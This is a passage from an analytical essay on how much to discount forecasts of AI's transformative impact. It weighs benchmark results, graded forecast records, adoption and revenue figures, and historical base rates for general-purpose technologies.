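He combined these into a weighted average of about 16%, giving the most weight to new species. That figure isn't a base rate for transformation, because it mixes a probability with three shares of resources, as he acknowledges, and because an AI could transform the economy while people kept control of everything.

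Small choices also matter a lot when the reference class is species. In a related estimate of extinction risk, Freitas-Groff notes that half of all large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. He knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so the average across all eight is 6% per species. Across 450 species of primate, the average falls to 0.1%.

Still, he has a good answer to the complaint that anyone can pick a reference class to suit their conclusion. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing many shows which ones someone must rely on to reach a very high or very low number.

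### Is the dispute really about history?

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they have different beliefs about how technology changes over time. It divides them into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", who disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what path technology follows in the long run. Strong transformationalists think radical change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely.

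The belief that progress accelerates dates back at least to the early 1900s, when the historian Henry Adams extrapolated a general law of acceleration from the growth of coal extraction. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil later argued that overall progress stays exponential because new technologies keep replacing those that level off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the weaker position that superintelligence is likely if current trends continue and it proves technically possible.

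Fisher and Severini's claim fits the exchange between deBoer and Alexander well. They disagree about whether to measure history in years or in economic progress, and no test of an AI system could settle that. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar disagreement with *AI 2027*. According to daily.dev's summary of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they find it hard to reach a middle ground because the two sides make such different assumptions about what causes technology and society to change.

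But the claim goes too far if it means that technical evidence hardly matters. Whether past technologies are a good guide depends largely on whether AI can do nearly all of AI research, which is a technical question. Ramani and Wang's case also depended partly on what AI could not do in 2023. According to a commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

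Fisher and Severini are right that strong transformationalists have a lot to prove, because they claim transformation is inevitable and a single serious obstacle would refute that. Someone who gives transformation a 30% chance has much less to prove. A skeptic who is nearly certain that transformation won't happen also relies on a theory of history, namely that the future will keep resembling the past two centuries.

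DeBoer has at least proposed a measurable test. He offered Alexander a bet that the American economy will remain basically "normal" through February 2029, Kling reports in *AI and the Economy*. *zeshen's shortform* lists some of the conditions for him to win. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%, output must be no more than 35% above its February 2026 level, and labor productivity must not grow by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years.

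The bet would be a fair test of the fastest scenarios, but its limits are so wide that output could grow by 10% a year without breaking them. If labor productivity across the whole economy grew by 5.3% a year, the rate at which American factories improved in the 1920s, it would rise by about 17% in three years. So DeBoer could win even if AI turned out to be as important as electricity.

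## Which AI claims have already come true, and what discount is left

Some claims about AI have already come true, so the failure rate of old forecasts is no reason to doubt them. Others still depend on companies adopting AI, or on economic changes that would take years to show up. How much to discount each claim depends on which stages AI has already passed.

### What AI can do

Mathematics has the clearest record. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test of original problems from more than 60 mathematicians, and the leading models solved under 2% of them. Epoch AI added a harder set, called Tier 4, in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the contributors, mostly professors and postdocs, spent a few weeks researching a question in their own field and turned the result into a problem whose answer a computer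 could check. The best score at first was about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, scored 97.6%. It also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. With those 19 faulty problems, a perfect model might have scored only about 62% on the old version. Counting only the 31 sound problems would raise the launch score from 5% to about 8%, so the corrections explain little of the improvement. Scores had also been rising before the corrections, with 13% for GPT-5 Pro in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

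OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and only 25% of those it had seen.

A model can sometimes find the right answer by a numerical shortcut without being able to prove it. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, therefore has experts grade complete solutions. In October 2026 thirty reviewers graded five systems on ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and that a more elaborate system built on Astra solved nine for $1,888. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

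AI has also solved problems that no one had solved before. In September 2026 it seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom object in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announce successes and not failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". RAND introduced the same defect when it selected its panel's best forecasts.

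Adamczewski and Bloom counted failures as well as successes when they gave five models the same 68 unsolved problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other models solved none. Bloom had picked the 68 partly for their difficulty, and a larger budget might well have produced more solutions. So AI can solve some famous open problems, but in the summer of 2026 a $300 attempt at a hard one would probably have failed.

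Ordinary office work is harder to grade. Epoch AI tried six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### Did forecasters expect too much?

The writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did somewhat better. The table shows some of the forecasts in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

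| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
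| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026, if the solution is confirmed |

Task length here means how long the task would take a person. The last row is the most striking, because the researchers' median estimate in a December 2024 survey was almost thirty years, and AI seems to have reached the milestone in under two. Todd had given it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

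Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, which gave him some incentive to find others too cautious. However, he marks several of his own forecasts as too slow, and benchmark scores leave little room for generous grading. A bigger limitation is that these aren't six independent tests. All the forecasts cover the same short period and mostly concern the same few companies' models, so one burst of progress could have exceeded nearly all of them.

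AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, gives the opposite impression. By August 2026 it had settled five predictions. Only the prediction that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025.

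The Ledger's score of one in five is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 4% to 62%, so it can't settle much. A plausible reason for the difference is that Todd mostly scores people who answered a survey, while the Ledger picks predictions that attracted attention, often from people with an AI product to sell. The misses also mostly concern jobs and general intelligence, not test scores.

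At least one of the missed predictions looks late rather than wrong. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude reached that share at the company. Most other companies are probably well below it.

Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo came to a similar view of their own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. At that speed, a change that the scenario placed a year ahead takes 16 months. Even if they graded themselves generously, this error is much smaller than those of many older forecasts, which missed by decades.

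### When experts heralded AI

AI has not always been on the lists. *Trends in science and technology forecasts from a Delphi survey search on generative AI and artificial intelligence* (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025) found 122 topics containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in Japan's national surveys.

| Survey year | AI topics |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 13 |
| 1992 | 14 |
| 1997 | 10 |
| 2001 | 5 |
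| 2005 | 1 |
| 2010 | 0 |
| 2015 | 6 |
| 2019 | 29 |
| 2025 | 44 |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two peaks to the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010. Panels choose their topics a few years before a survey comes out, so the numbers lag behind the excitement.

The 1987 survey included a workstation that would stand in for a secretary, a teaching system with a veteran teacher's knowledge, and a household AI that would check the health of elderly and disabled people. The only AI topic left in 2005 was a chip that could understand emotions. The AI topics in the 2025 survey are much more ambitious. They include a general-purpose AI that outperforms specialists, an AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment, and the use of AI to create jobs and halve working hours. Experts rated that last topic among the most important of the 122.

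Someone who judged AI's prospects by the number of topics would have been most hopeful in 1992 and would have given up in 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT. The search misses topics that describe AI without naming it, so the zero doesn't mean experts expected nothing. But it shows that the attention a technology gets can be a very poor guide to how soon it will arrive.

A forecaster's record on AI can also look hopeless or quite good depending on which list we score and when. A chatbot can now do a good deal of the secretary's and teacher's work described in the 1987 survey, almost forty years later, but someone scoring that survey after twenty years would probably have marked both as failures. Some of the AI topics from 2015 have already been achieved after eleven years, such as an AI that understands people's conversation and joins in.

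### How many people use it

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, or about 15% of the world's population. Far fewer use its tools for longer pieces of work. Sanyi Shenghuo's *OpenAI releases several new products as ChatGPT passes 1.2 billion weekly users* (2026) reports just over 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex, equal to 3% of the total.

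The share of employees who use AI at work depends on how often someone has to use it to count as a user. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.

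If wide use means use by at least half of the people or firms that could use a technology, AI has reached that level among employees on the loosest definition of use, but not for daily use or among businesses as a whole. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Rising use and falling costs were two of the better signs that a slow technology would eventually succeed.

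### What it has done to the economy

Sales of AI have grown very quickly, but companies count them differently. Several news outlets reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the real figure was $50 billion. The higher figure had been adjusted so that investors could compare OpenAI with Anthropic. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

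Todd's $100 billion is for July, before the $70 billion figure appeared, so the correction may not affect it. Even if it does, the superforecasters were probably still too low. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $65 billion in September, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports actual revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, or $68 billion a year. Together, Anthropic's $65 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion make $115 billion. If OpenAI's accounting would reduce Anthropic's revenue by two-sevenths, as it does OpenAI's, the total drops to about $96 billion, still above $90 billion. That thin margin would disappear if Anthropic relied much more heavily on partners than OpenAI does.

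Nolan also reports that Anthropic's growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss. Todd had predicted $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and accepts that this may be too high.

Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but not that they profit from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, which is disappointing because the share was the same as before even though use had risen. Newer users may have gained less than earlier ones, or they may not yet have reorganized their work, as American factories had to do to benefit from electric motors.

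MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research on programming by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The formula for bottlenecks shows how this can happen. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and releases rise by 30%, coding accounts for about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest might be deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If coding is 36% of the work, doubling its speed raises releases by about 22%, and even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. These figures are rough, because the 2.8 is the top of a range and people may have used AI to write code that they never meant to release.

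The evidence on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that the total number employed shows no discernible drop. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) describes a Canadian study in which youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak job market for young people could therefore explain part of the apparent effect of AI.

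Todd, like most of the forecasters he scored, expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now, and it has not had one. Those forecasters were right about the economy but underestimated what AI would be able to do.

### The discount on a new capability

A claim that AI can solve research-level mathematics problems with short known solutions needs no discount, because AI already solves them. Forecasts of further abilities still need one. For example, a forecast of an 80% chance that AI will do all 11 of Epoch AI's office tasks as well as its staff by the end of 2028 would need a discount.

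If this forecaster is as overconfident as Kahn and Wiener were about computing, the odds are about 3 times too high. Dividing the odds of 4 to 1 by 3 lowers the probability from 80% to 57%. Alternatively, we could keep the 80% and move the date. AI company leaders' predictions took one to three times as long to come true as the leaders said, so two years becomes two to six, which puts the date between the end of 2028 and the end of 2032. Making both corrections in full would count the same lateness twice.

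Both calculations assume that the forecaster resembles people who make bold public predictions. The recent record gives no reason to lower the median forecast of a survey panel. But raising it would be risky, because the 18 months of underestimates may be due more to that period than to how the panel forecasts.

### The discount on wide use

A claim that most American businesses will use AI by the end of 2028 would come true only if AI spread more than twice as fast as electric motors did in American factories. A quarter of businesses use AI today. Electric motors supplied about a quarter of factory power in 1909 and 53% in 1919. At that pace, AI would reach half of all businesses in late 2035. At twice that pace, it would do so by the middle of 2031.

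This assumes that the share of businesses using AI will grow much as the share of power from motors did, although a business counts as using AI even if it uses very little. Doubling the speed is a guess, made because AI runs on equipment that businesses already own. The claim could still come true on time if adoption speeds up, but two years would be very fast.

The chance that most businesses will use AI eventually is much higher. No old list shows how often a technology already used by a quarter of businesses went on to reach half. With use rising and prices falling, 90% seems reasonable, so this claim needs a large correction to its date and only a small one to its probability.

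### The discount on another electricity

Suppose someone is 95% sure that AI will become a general-purpose technology. The 1% to 3% rate for all heralded technologies is too low a starting point for judging that estimate, because AI already works. A fairer starting point is the rate among the roughly 45 forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list that came true. These included one to three separate general-purpose technologies, depending on whether lasers and biotechnology count, for a rate of 2% to 7%.

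That class is still too broad, since it includes satellite television, whereas AI is already used in many kinds of business and is still improving quickly. If five of the 45 successes were like AI in both respects at some point, and those five included all the general-purpose technologies, the chance for AI is 20% to 60%. If there were ten instead of five, it would be 10% to 30%.

AI has also begun to help researchers in another field, mathematics. Suppose such early help is three times as common among technologies that become general-purpose as among other widely used ones. Tripling the odds raises the 20–60% range to 43–82%, so the 95% claim drops to about 40–80%.

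The five and the three are judgments, so readers can substitute their own numbers. The weak economic results so far should lower the answer only a little, because electric motors were also slow to produce economic gains.

### The discount on another industrial revolution

At most 4% to 8% of general-purpose technologies started a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Multiplying this by the 43% to 82% chance that AI becomes a general-purpose technology gives a 2% to 7% chance that AI starts such a change. So if AI is like earlier general-purpose technologies, a forecast of 50% should be discounted to about 5%.

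AI may differ from earlier technologies if it can take over its own development. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% took no time at all and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster, a useful but not revolutionary gain. The rapid rise since February matters more, because the speedup grows sharply as the remaining share shrinks.

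To allow for this, we need the chance that AI comes to do nearly all AI research, and the chance that a revolution follows if it does. In the table, we keep the 5% for the case in which AI never does nearly all AI research.

| Chance that AI does nearly all AI research | Result if a revolution follows 10% of the time | Result if it follows 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 10% |
| 50% | 8% | 28% |
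| 90% | 10% | 46% |

The 28% is half of 50% plus half of 5%. Someone who puts both chances at 70% gets about 50%, so the forecaster's claim isn't absurd. But it depends almost entirely on those two chances, which can't be estimated from the old lists.

The recent record is better evidence that AI will take over its own research than that this will transform society. AI went from weak to strong at mathematics within two years, which forecasters mostly failed to predict. Profits, software releases and total output have not made a similar jump. If the work AI can't do keeps limiting the economy this much, the probability of transformation stays at 10% or below, even if AI is almost certain to take over its own research.

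The predicted date needs a separate correction. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029, and they expect slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delay. Even then, superintelligence would first exist inside a few companies, and factories, hospitals and power grids would have to change before most people lived differently.
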